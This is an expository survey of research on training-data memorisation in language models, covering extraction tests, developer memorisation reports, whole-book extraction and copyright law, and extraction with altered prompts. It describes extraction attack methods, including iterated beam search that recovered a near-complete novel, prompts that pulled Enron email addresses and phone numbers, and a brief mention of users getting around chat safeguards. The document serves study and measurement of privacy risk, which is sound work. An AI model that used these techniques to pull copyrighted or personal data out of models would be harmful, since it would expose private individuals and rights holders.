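Pythia, GPT-Neo, Llama and OPT are autoregressive models, which write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in an order that can change from one run to the next. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* defines an attempt for such a model as one complete run:

1. The tester gives the model the prefix, followed by a blank for each token of the target suffix.
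2. The model predicts a token for every blank, and the program accepts some of these predictions.
3. The model runs again with the accepted tokens in view, until no blanks remain.

An attempt budget of n means n independent runs from the same prefix and blanks. The product of the correct tokens' probabilities depends on the order in which the program fills the blanks, so p_z is the average of that product over many random orders.

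The number of steps matters because the model samples all the tokens within a step independently. Suppose two blanks hide "Los Angeles", and the model assigns probability 0.5 each to "Los Angeles" and "New York". If it fills both blanks in one step, each word is right with probability 0.5, so the pair is right with probability 0.25, and "Los York" is just as likely. If it fills one blank first, the second word will always match the first, so the probability of "Los Angeles" rises to 0.5.

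The paper proves that, for a fixed order, splitting generation into finer steps never makes an exact match less likely, provided that seeing more of the true text never makes the remaining tokens less probable. It also describes autoregressive models as the limiting case, with one token per step from left to right, and suggests that they set an upper limit on exact memorisation. The proof does not support this upper limit, because it only compares coarse and fine steps for one model with one order. A diffusion model and an autoregressive model have different parameters and may give the same text quite different probabilities.

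To compare the two designs, the researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, with the same tokeniser and amount of computation. They then fine-tuned both for one pass over the Enron emails. The test used 100-token prompts, 3,000 leading up to an email address and 3,000 leading up to a phone number, with a budget of 10,000 attempts. They fine-tuned and tested LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, in the same way.

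| Model and number of steps | Email addresses, p = 0.5 | Email addresses, p = 0.99 | Phone numbers, p = 0.5 | Phone numbers, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion 1.1B, one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion 1.1B, one token per step | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoregressive 1.1B | 213 | 139 | 5 | 3 |
| LLaDA-8B, one step | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| LLaDA-8B, one token per step | 179 | 122 | 23 | 17 |

The autoregressive model revealed 13 times as many email addresses as the matched diffusion model, a difference far too large to come from the choice of prompts. This is good evidence that these two models differ in how much they reveal, but weaker evidence about the two designs in general, because the researchers trained only one matched pair and equal computation does not guarantee that both models learned equally well.

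The researchers acknowledge that the test also suits the autoregressive model, which is trained to continue text from left to right. A diffusion model learns to fill gaps anywhere, so an attacker who knew the text on both sides of an address might extract it from that model more often. The paper's definition allows such prompts, but the comparison in the table does not include them.

LLaDA-8B's results are harder to interpret. The paper calls it only comparable to the 1.1B autoregressive model, which is fair for email addresses, but LLaDA-8B reproduced more than four times as many phone numbers. It also had about 150 times as many training tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either size or design.

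### What developers report

Google has published memorisation rates for several generations of its models, using the one-attempt test. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) sampled more than 700,000 training documents and used a prefix and suffix of 50 tokens each. It counted a passage as exactly memorised if the output matched every suffix token, and as approximately memorised if the output was within an edit distance of 10%. The method follows the report on Gemini 1.5, which Hayes and colleagues cite as an example of greedy testing.

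Gemini 2.5 had lower rates than earlier models. Approximate memorisation was relatively common in some of the newer models, as it had been in Gemini 1.5. There it was about 14 times as frequent as exact memorisation, compared with 1.5 times in the first Gemma models. The report describes approximate memorisation as less severe. But if approximate matches differ from the training text mostly in punctuation, comparing only exact matches makes the newer models look much better than they are.

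In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) applied the same definitions to about a million training samples and found no memorisation in their differentially private model. By the rule of three, the true rate for text sampled this way is probably below three in a million. Uniform samples consist mostly of text that occurs only a few times, so the result provides little evidence about a passage with hundreds of copies.

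VaultGemma also has a mathematical guarantee that limits p_z directly. Averaged over the randomness in training, the probability of reproducing a given 1,024-token training sequence is at most about 7.4 times what it would be if that sequence were left out, plus about 10⁻¹⁰. But copies count as separate sequences, and the developers included some documents up to seven times. For seven copies the factor is 7.4⁷, or more than a million, and the added term grows too.

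Other developers use different measures. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, tests memorisation of Gutenberg passages that the developers inserted into the training data up to 128 times. They gave the models prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens and scored the next 500 with Rouge-L. The average stayed at about 0.18, the level for unrelated books. The developers credit Goldfish Loss, a training method that leaves some tokens out of the training objective so that the model never learns an unbroken passage. The result is impressive next to the scores above 0.95 in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, but an average can hide a few failures. If the models recited 1% of the passages perfectly, the average would rise only from 0.18 to about 0.19.

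*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese web pages, uses another measure. The researchers gave a model the first half of a document and counted how many words it reproduced before its first mistake. They found similar results for AMALIA, a model trained on the collection, and EuroLLM, the model its developers started from. EuroLLM serves as a control because it shows how much of the text a model can reproduce without this extra training. The control is imperfect because EuroLLM's own training data may contain some of the same pages.

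| Report | Text tested | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5* | 50-token suffixes from over 700,000 training documents | Share matched exactly or within 10% |
| *VaultGemma* | 50-token suffixes from about a million training samples | Share matched exactly or within 10% |
| *Apertus* | 500-token suffixes from inserted book passages | Average Rouge-L score |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | Second halves of web documents | Number of words before the first mistake |

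Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) gives no memorisation rate. It says only that the developers filtered the training data, partly to reduce the risk of recitation.

Extraction rates with the same definition can still differ because the models were tested on different text. *VaultGemma* shows falling rates over successive generations of Gemma and attributes the fall to changes in architecture and training. But Google tested each generation on its own training data, whose composition may also have changed. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports an overall rate below 0.1%, with more memorisation of code, wikis and scientific text than of other sources. If a model memorised 1% of code and 0.05% of everything else, reducing the share of code in the sample from 20% to 10% would by itself lower the overall rate from 0.24% to 0.145%.

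### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs passages known to be in every model's training data. The first *Gemma* (2024) report compared Gemma with PaLM, an earlier Google model. The existing method used text common to the training data of different models, but Gemma's data overlapped less with PaLM's, which made Gemma's extraction rate look much lower. Hayes and colleagues did not know the exact training data of Llama or OPT. They tested both on 10,000 Common Crawl passages, and OPT 6.7B had the higher extraction rate. OPT may memorise more, or more of the passages may have been in its training data.

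Every model should be tested on the same passages with the same decoding scheme. Tiwari and Suh tested Llama and OPT on different collections, so their results can't be used to compare the two models. Using the same passages also lets testers compare models one passage at a time. Studies of books do this for an entire work, although usually without access to the training data.

Differences between tokenisers can distort a comparison even when both models are tested on the same documents. If one model's tokeniser covers 200 characters with 50 tokens and another's needs 60, a 50-token test of the second model covers only about 167 characters. If both models give each character a probability of 0.98, p_z is 0.018 for the first and 0.034 for the second, so the second looks nearly twice as likely to leak. Pythia and GPT-Neo have different tokenisers, so this could affect their comparison.

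The remedy is to fix the target text and let each model split it into as many tokens as it needs. Barmina and colleagues did something similar by measuring every target in the tokens of a third model, Llama 2, after removing differences in spacing. *Fine PT-PT Web* counts words, which has the same effect. Top-k sampling still makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because it discards tokens at every step and a tokeniser that splits the text more finely gives the target more chances to fall outside the top k. Random sampling at T = 1 avoids this.

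Each model also needs its own false-positive rate. A larger model may memorise more and also predict unseen text better, so part of its higher extraction rate may not come from memorisation. Cooper and colleagues scored the same 4,988 unseen Wikipedia passages on the 7B, 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, and set a separate cut-off for each model. They did this under both top-k and random sampling. Under random sampling, no passage scored zero, and the scores for 50-token suffixes covered about a hundred orders of magnitude.

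Finally, a comparison needs confidence intervals. For a rate of 0.76% measured on 10,000 passages, the 95% interval is about 0.59% to 0.93%. Barmina and colleagues give such intervals for Comma and DFM, two models with public training data. In one test, 2.15% of Comma's outputs contained a long match with the training data (interval 1.35% to 3.01%), compared with 1.93% of DFM's (1.17% to 2.76%). With ten attempts per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one match was 3.1% for Comma and 2.9% for DFM. These results don't justify ranking one model above the other.

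Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. If both models face the same passages, only the passages on which they disagree are evidence of which has the higher extraction rate. Suppose one model reproduces 76 of 10,000 passages and the other 66. If they disagree on 14 passages, 12 in one direction and 2 in the other, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If they disagree on 110, split 60 to 50, the difference could easily be due to chance.

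These calculations all treat the passages as independent, but emails often are not. A reply may quote the message before it, so ten emails from one conversation can contain the same paragraph, and a model that has memorised that paragraph may succeed on all ten. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole conversations instead of single emails when computing the interval, which usually widens it.

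## Extraction from whole books and the copyright dispute

A copyright claim concerns a particular work, so an extraction rate for random passages from thousands of works is of little use to a court. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues calculate the single-attempt probability, p_z, at closely spaced points throughout each book, which shows how much of the book a model can reproduce and where.

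### Overlapping windows and coverage

Each test uses a 100-token window, with the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the target suffix. A new window starts every ten characters, so *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap because outsiders rarely know how a developer split a book into training sequences, and a model that fails to reproduce the suffix from one starting point may succeed from another a few characters later.

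The researchers then calculate coverage. For a probability cut-off τ,

coverage = (characters inside at least one suffix with p_z ≥ τ) / (characters in the whole book).

The prefix of a successful window does not count, because the tester supplied it.

Coverage can be much higher than the share of windows extracted. For example, suppose an invented book of 10,000 characters has 1,000 windows, each with a 200-character suffix, ignoring the few that would run off the end. If the model reproduces 20 of the suffixes, it has extracted 2% of the windows, but those suffixes cover 40% of the book if they don't overlap.

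| Position of the 20 suffixes | Share of windows extracted | Characters covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each starts 10 characters after the one before | 2% | 390 | 3.9% |
| None overlap | 2% | 4,000 | 40% |

In the first row, the first suffix covers 200 characters and each of the other 19 adds 10. In the second row, every suffix adds 200.

The gap is large for real books too. With Llama 2 70B, coverage of *The Great Gatsby* is 72% at a cut-off of 0.001. For the same book and model, the March 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction took windows 20 characters apart, and only about 20% of them reached that cut-off for the exact text. Coverage is higher because each character lies in many suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them reaches the cut-off. Coverage is therefore a reasonable measure of how much of the text the model holds, but someone who prompts from a random point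 in the book will succeed less often than the figure suggests.

### Results for 200 books

Cooper and colleagues took their books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers have used as training data. They drew 100 books at random and chose another 100, including bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ten of these, the Llama models and Pythia 12B, were trained on Books3. The developers of DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B have not said whether they used it, and Phi 4 served as a control. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the models that companies sell now.

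The table gives coverage at a cut-off of 0.001, using top-k sampling with k = 40.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 88.8% | 26.9% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
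| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

(The Books3 edition of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* includes a foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B has not memorised, so its coverage of the novel itself is higher than 81.2%.)

The researchers extracted little from most books. With Llama 3.1 70B, which generally reproduced more than any other model, coverage was below 2% for 126 of the 200 books, above 10% for 41 and above 50% for 15. The text they extracted from the low-coverage books was often boilerplate, such as the copyright notice.

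Coverage varies widely between models as well as between books. Meta trained all its Llama models on Books3, yet coverage of *Ulysses* rises from 1.6% with Llama 1 65B to 76.1% with Llama 3.1 70B, which is only slightly larger. Pythia 12B was also trained on these books but reproduces almost nothing from them. A book's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised it. Cooper and colleagues attribute the differences to training choices, but they did not test which ones. Famous books are also more likely to be memorised, since websites quote them at length.

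A coverage figure means little without its cut-off. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Cut-off | Average attempts at the cut-off | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

At a cut-off of 0.001, coverage with Llama 3.1 70B reaches 96.3%. Depending on the cut-off, one could accurately say that the model reproduces nearly all of the novel or less than half of it. A lower cut-off can change coverage even more. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the same model's coverage is 10.1% at 0.001 but 68.5% at a cut-off taken from a matched control.

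Longer prefixes can raise coverage. For *Beloved* with Llama 3.1 70B, coverage rose from 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, but for some other books in the training data it stayed close to zero at every prefix length.

### What an average hides

Cooper and colleagues also measured ordinary extraction rates on Books3. They drew ten passages from each of 4,000 random books, and did this three times with different books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, and about 0.6% of its passages had a p_z of at least 0.001.

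That rate would be the same if the model had memorised 0.6% of every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing from the other 198,800. The difference matters for copyright, because a whole novel clearly could support a claim but a few stray sentences might not. The real distribution lies between these extremes and is very uneven. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the 200 tested books is about 11%, taking a simple average of the published figures. More than half of that average comes from the 15 books with coverage above 50%, and few of the 200 are close to 11%. The average is also not an estimate for Books3 as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included famous titles.

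Verbatim reproduction is rare for most of the 200 books, but plainly not for *The Great Gatsby*. Averages can hide such exceptions, and people who consider memorisation a marginal problem often rely on them. For example, Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a policy brief on privacy law, argues that verbatim reproduction is rare and that narrative prose seldom reappears in its original form.

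The brief also gives a misleading figure of 0.1% for the rate of memorised texts in the GPT-2 attack. Stout divides the 604 memorised texts found by the more than 600,000 texts the model generated, but the researchers checked only 1,800 of the generated texts, so the true rate is unknown.

### From 50 tokens to a whole book

The test supplies the true prefix for every window, so high coverage does not mean that a model will recite a book from beginning to end. Someone rebuilding a book this way would need at least half of it to begin with. For the less probable suffixes, they would also have to pick out the real text from about a thousand outputs.

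Random sampling would almost never produce a whole book without an error, even from a model that had memorised it very well. The first Harry Potter novel is about 106,000 tokens, or 2,120 blocks of 50 tokens. If the model had a 0.95 probability of reproducing each block given the true text before it, the probability of reproducing the whole book would be 0.95²¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷.

Deterministic decoding avoids this problem. Greedy decoding, for instance, reproduces every block whose probability is above 0.5. Success depends on whether the true text ranks at or near the top throughout.

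Cooper and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with beam search. They gave the model the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", generated 50 tokens, added them to the prompt and repeated the process. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 at each step, so the prompt soon contained only the model's own output. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, which scored 0.992 out of 1 on a word-by-word comparison with the original.

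Most of the differences were in formatting or in British versus American spelling, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. A remark by Hagrid about returning a motorbike to Sirius comes from editions printed before 2004, though it first seemed to be the model's invention.

The model tended to signal the end of the text after each chapter, and the program helped it continue by inserting the next chapter heading. The researchers made nine runs and found that some settings, such as generating too many tokens per step, caused the output to diverge from the book. They describe the result as proof that such a recovery is possible, and did not try to establish how often it is.

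This probably worked so well because the prompt was long. With 50-token prefixes, suffixes with a p_z of at least 0.5 cover only 43.3% of the novel, but p_z approaches 1 as the prefix grows.

The same procedure failed to reproduce the text of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data. The model instead wrote an original story in a similar style. It named the narrator James Stark and called him Sandman Slim, although neither name was in the prompt, so it had evidently learned something about the book.

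### Is a probable text already a copy?

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed stably enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it. A disk that holds a model is a material object, and the model's parameters do not change from one prompt to the next. It is unclear whether a book is fixed in those parameters if the model produces its text on some attempts but not others.

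Whether a model's parameters contain a copy of a book matters even if nobody ever asks the model for the book. If they do, making the model infringes copyright unless a defence applies, and so does making each further copy of the model. Developers who publish their models would be most exposed, because each download makes another copy. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from one popular website 105,029 times in May 2025 alone. Statutory damages in the US can reach $150,000 for each infringed work.

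Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that courts will apply a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. Cooper led the study of books, and Lemley co-wrote it. Lemley has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

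Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, because a short prompt produces the book every time. In their view, the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim*, which it could not reproduce. The difficult cases are books that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the model probably does not contain copies of these books in the legal sense.

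They argue from the model's other outputs. If a model reproduces a passage once in 1,000 attempts, it can also produce the 999 other texts, and nobody would say that all of those were already stored inside it. If every possible output counted as stored, the model would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. On this view, the model creates the passage when someone prompts it. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to Microsoft Word, which contains everything needed to write *Hamlet* but does not contain *Hamlet*.

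Lemley and Cooper also compare it to video games. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a US appeals court held that files describing new levels for a game infringed the game's copyright, because the levels drew on artwork stored in the game. *No Man's Sky* is a harder case, since it generates planets as the player reaches them. Lemley and Cooper expect a court to say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet fixed in the game.

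They raise an important objection themselves. The memorised passage may have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in a hundred million. In another 1,000 attempts, the passage would be expected to appear once more, but the other 999 texts would almost certainly differ from those in the first 1,000. The comparison with Word is weak because Word has no tendency to produce one text over another. The argument does show that a model can produce a text without storing it, but it doesn't rule out storage when a text is far more probable than the alternatives.

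The number of attempts is also an unreliable measure of effort, because beam search can often recover in one attempt text that sampling would need about a thousand attempts to produce. A better search method could therefore make a book much easier to extract without any change to the model.

Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may change as extraction research improves, but they describe the role of effort in two ways. In one place they treat easy extraction as evidence that the work is present in the model. In another they say that the model contains a copy if and only if extraction is easy. On the first account, a better method reveals a copy that was already there. On the second, an unchanged model becomes an infringing copy when somebody publishes a new algorithm, which would be a strange result for a law about fixed objects.

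They also overstate the extraction probability for a 50-token prompt, which they put above 95% throughout *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the study itself, suffixes with a p_z of at least 0.25 cover only 54.4% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The 95% figure may come from tests with longer prompts. The error does not affect their conclusion about the Harry Potter novel, which rests on the recovery of the whole text.

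### Opposing views and early rulings

Some lawyers would find a copy in more cases. Lemley and Cooper report that in 2025 the US Copyright Office took the view that anything contained in a model's parameters is fixed there. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann had made a similar argument in an earlier article, on the condition that the probability of reproduction is high enough to rule out coincidence. Judging by the control books, a p_z of 0.001 for a 50-token suffix easily meets that standard. Lemley and Cooper agree that such a probability proves memorisation, but deny that it proves a lasting copy.

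Others would keep the model out of copyright disputes altogether. According to Lemley and Cooper, Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt to show what a model contains, and liken it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system draws the picture from the scan, whereas the model itself generates the extracted text. The tests on unseen books support this reply, because similar prompts almost never extract text from those books.

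The same model can hold nearly all of one book and no detectable text from another. This contradicts the simpler positions that parties to lawsuits have tended to take. Plaintiffs have described language models as machines that store and recombine copies of their books, while defendants have said that models hold only statistical correlations and that memorisation is a rare bug.

Courts in Europe have reached different conclusions. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. That ruling is under appeal. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs from Getty Images. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model and considered different evidence, so neither ruling settles how a court should treat a text that a model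 reproduces once in 1,000 attempts.

US judges have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called it "nonsensical". According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised.

### Attempts, users and defences

Even if a court found a copy in the model, the number of attempts needed to extract it could still matter. US law excuses trivial copying, and courts consider both how much was copied and how noticeable it is. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy might count as trivial if it takes 1,000 prompts to extract or if a company's filters keep it from users. They acknowledge that this would extend the existing doctrine.

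A developer could also argue fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025, two US district courts accepted that defence for training language models. The defence may be harder to apply to a published model, because the model is the product and not just a step in making one.

The effort needed to get an infringing output may affect who is responsible for it. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against the developer is stronger if a simple prompt produces the text. If a plaintiff's lawyer sends thousands of prompts to obtain one infringing passage, the lawyer looks more like the person who made the copy. But when many people use the model, counting one person's attempts can understate how often a passage reaches somebody.

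Extraction also complicates a precedent that AI companies often cite. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an appeals court allowed Google to scan books for a search service that showed only short snippets. The court rejected the concern that hackers might steal the full texts from Google's computers. With some language models, however, people can recover parts of books from the product itself. Cooper and colleagues doubt that many readers will do this, since there are easier ways to pirate a novel.

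The differences between books are also a problem for plaintiffs. Many of the lawsuits are class actions, which require class members to have common questions and a common injury, but memorisation varies even among books by one author. With Llama 3.1 70B, coverage is 14.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, 0.9% for his novel *The Water Dancer* and zero for his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

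Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because each book would need its own test against each model. Testing 200 books, about 0.1% of Books3, took them 394 days of GPU time. Claims about how a company acquired its training data do not have this problem, because a developer that downloaded all of Books3 copied every book in it, including those its model cannot reproduce.

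## Extraction by users who do not hold the exact training prefix

An (n, p) figure applies to someone who prompts the model with the exact text that precedes the target passage in the training data. Some people have that text, such as an attacker with a partly redacted document or a reader with the free opening of a paid article. Most users don't, and their chance of receiving the passage may be much lower or, less obviously, higher.

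### Why the true prefix looks like an upper limit

Training adjusted the model to continue the true prefix, so the discoverable rate looks like an upper bound on what anyone can extract. The amount that actual attacks extract looks like a lower bound. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, calls both bounds loose.

The two bounds were once far apart. Models reproduced roughly 1% of their training data when prompted with text from it, while the GPT-2 attack had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of that model's data. Nasr and colleagues found that most of the gap came from the difficulty of checking outputs rather than from poor prompts.

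Their own attack recovered about a third of the discoverable passages, along with hundreds that the greedy prefix test had missed, so the ceiling is not strict. Such misses may come from greedy decoding or from the prefix itself. The prefix may be too short, which Carlini and colleagues called the "discoverability phenomenon", or it may usually be followed by other text. Suppose a web page prints a poem after a standard menu that also appears on thousands of other pages. The model would give the poem little probability after the menu, but might recite it from its title.

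Cooper and colleagues add in their July 2026 paper that a model can memorise a sequence that no prompt reliably extracts. Even finding the best prompt for every passage would therefore set an upper limit on extraction but not on memorisation.

### Text placed before the prefix

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* measured the probability of the 32-token suffixes of about 50,000 web passages, first given the prefix alone and then with a document placed before the prefix. The second setup imitates systems that retrieve documents to help a model answer. A suffix counted as extractable if its probability was above about 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to an even chance of success in about six million attempts.

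These are the results for Llama 3 8B when the added document was the one most closely related to the prefix. The last two columns follow from the overlap scores in the paper.

| Prefix length | Extractable alone | Extractable with document | Only alone | Only with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| 64 tokens | 384 | 387 | 23 | 26 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |

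For this model and these documents, the paper's conclusion that context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it holds only for the shortest prefix. With longer prefixes, the added document makes slightly more passages extractable than it suppresses.

Most of the changes involve passages close to the cut-off, but some are very large. Llama 3 8B gave the continuation of a line from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ after the prefix alone. Adding a retrieved text that began with a question about words for people who love silence raised the probability to 0.00015 and cut the average number of attempts needed for a success from 1.7 billion to about 6,700. In another case, an unrelated question about statistics reduced the probability of some Yellow Pages boilerplate from about 6% to 3 × 10⁻²².

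Some such gains are not evidence of memorisation. In one of the paper's examples, a forum post repeats itself, so the prefix already contains the whole target suffix and the model only has to copy it. Running the same test on unseen passages would show how often this happens.

Chat formatting had a larger effect on extraction than the retrieved documents. Chat products insert a marker between the user's text and the reply, so the model begins an answer instead of continuing the passage. Adding this marker sharply lowered measured memorisation for all three models in the study, at every prefix length. Tests that use plain continuation can therefore overstate how much memorised text a chat user would receive. However, Nasr and colleagues showed that determined users can sometimes get around a chat model's safeguards, so the lower figure is not a reliable upper bound.

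### Combining prompts, model sizes and checkpoints

An attacker can try more than one prompt and more than one model. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, counted a passage as extracted if any combination of model and prompt in a chosen set reproduced it. They tested 100,000 sequences from Pythia's training data, usually with 50-token prompts and 50-token targets. They varied the prompt, the model size and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Every checkpoint came after the model had seen all the test sequences.

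Using prompts of several lengths extracted more passages than using only the longest, 500-token prompt. Some passages appeared only after a shorter prompt, so someone who holds 500 tokens of a document can extract more by also trying prompts that leave some of them out. Deleting or masking random tokens in the prompt lowered the extraction rate a lot, but it produced a few passages that the intact prompt had missed.

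Most of the passages extracted from the Pythia models were produced by all five sizes tested, but each size also produced some that no other did. Pythia 6.9B yielded many that the larger Pythia 12B missed. Of the three factors varied, using several checkpoints raised the extraction rate most, to as much as 1.5 times that of a single checkpoint. Varying two factors together gave two to three times the rate of the base setting, and varying all three raised it further, with diminishing gains. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the rates, but combining attacks still increased them.

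The researchers found similar gains for personal information. They prompted models with the text leading up to 2,000 personal details and counted a success if the right detail appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens. The best single setting revealed 22.16% of the details, combining model sizes revealed 30.97%, and combining checkpoints revealed 33.07%.

These gains show that a test of one model with one prompt misses a lot, but they don't show that varying the model and prompt works better than sampling repeatedly from one prompt. The paper's definition allows one output per combination of model and prompt, so the combined attacks had more attempts. A fairer comparison would give the single prompt the same number of samples. In Tiwari and Suh's tests of other models, 30 samples from one prompt could produce a similar gain over greedy decoding.

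More and colleagues also argue that, for the same computing budget, several attacks that each use little compute can extract more than a single attack that uses a lot. Their calculation assumes that doubling the prompt length quadruples the compute required. For prompts of a few hundred tokens, the compute comes much closer to doubling, so the calculation overestimates how much long prompts need.

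The checkpoint result applies mainly to open models. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order, and anyone can download their checkpoints. Successive commercial models may also share much of their training data, but outsiders rarely know how much.

### Why different prompts are not repeated attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ applies to n samples from one prompt. It does not apply to one sample from each of n prompts, even with an average probability in place of p_z.

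If ten prompts each have a 0.1 chance of producing a passage, trying each once has a 65% chance of producing it at least once. If one prompt has a chance of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one success is 92%. A tester who measured only one of the nine weak prompts and assumed all ten had a chance of 0.01 would estimate less than 10%.

For a single passage, the average gives too low an answer whenever the prompts differ. Combining extraction rates across many passages can give too high an answer. In the test of Llama 3 8B with 32-token prefixes, 116 passages were extractable from the prefix alone and 95 with a related document. Trying both prompts extracted 123 passages in total, because mostly the same passages succeeded both times. If success with one prompt were unrelated to success with the other, the two lists would hardly overlap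 and the total would be about 211.

### What models reproduce without being led to it

Barmina and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to reproduce training text from its propensity, which is how often it does so when the prompt is not designed to elicit it. They measured capability by prompting with the first 50 tokens of training documents, and propensity by prompting with everyday sentences written by volunteers and with sentences from unseen sources that resembled the training data. They generated ten outputs of up to 256 tokens for each prompt and searched each output for a stretch of at least 50 tokens that also appears in the training data.

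The ranges below cover four pairs of model and training set. The values in the last column come from applying the formula for independent attempts to the rates in the second column, as if every prompt had the same chance of success.

| Prompt | Outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in ten outputs | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% | 4–9% |
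| Sentence resembling training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% | 13–25% |
| Training prefix | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% | 61–77% |

For training prefixes, the formula predicts at least 1.7 times the observed share. Some prefixes repeatedly lead to training text, while most never do in ten attempts, so extra samples mostly repeat earlier successes. For everyday sentences, the prediction is nearly right, which suggests that many prompts each produce a match occasionally, rather than a few producing most of them. An ordinary user will seldom see a long match.

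The prefix test did not set an upper limit on how much training text a model could output. With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3 32B's outputs contained a long match, compared with about 9% after training prefixes. Much of the matching text was repetitive, and 72 of the 100 matching outputs that the researchers inspected were coding exercises or other code. But repetition does not explain all the matches. When the researchers counted only stretches that occur once in the training data of another model, Comma, they found them in 6.6% of unprompted outputs and 5.1% of outputs that followed a training prefix.

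These matches can come from any document, whereas an (n, p) figure concerns one chosen suffix. After a training prefix, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs reproduced the true 50-token continuation. Most of the long matches came from other documents, and a 256-token output has far more positions where a long match could occur than a 50-token test does.

Barmina and colleagues summarise the comparison as a propensity score:

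propensity score = rate with ordinary prompts / (rate with ordinary prompts + rate with training prefixes).

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For long matches, sentence prompts scored between 0.035 and 0.220, and OLMo 3 without a prompt scored 0.821. The score does not measure the amount of leakage, since a model with a rate of 0.1% in both settings scores the same as one with 10% in both.

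The sentence prompts only roughly represent real use. None of them is a request for a document by title or author, and all three models were base models, which had not been trained further to act as chat assistants. The researchers also removed every sentence that occurred in the training data. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences, so people evidently type short pieces of training text without knowing it.

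### Email addresses and phone numbers

An attacker who wants any real email address, rather than a particular person's, may hardly need training text. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (*On the Privacy of LLMs*, 2026) tested this with seven models trained on the Enron emails. They sent 5,000 prompts per run and checked the output against email addresses and phone numbers known to be in the training data. The table gives the average number of distinct matches per run for GPT-J 6B, which Nasr and colleagues call GPT-Neo 6B.

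| Prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank email header | 374 | 76 |
| Sentence asking the reader to send an email or similar | 114 | 59 |
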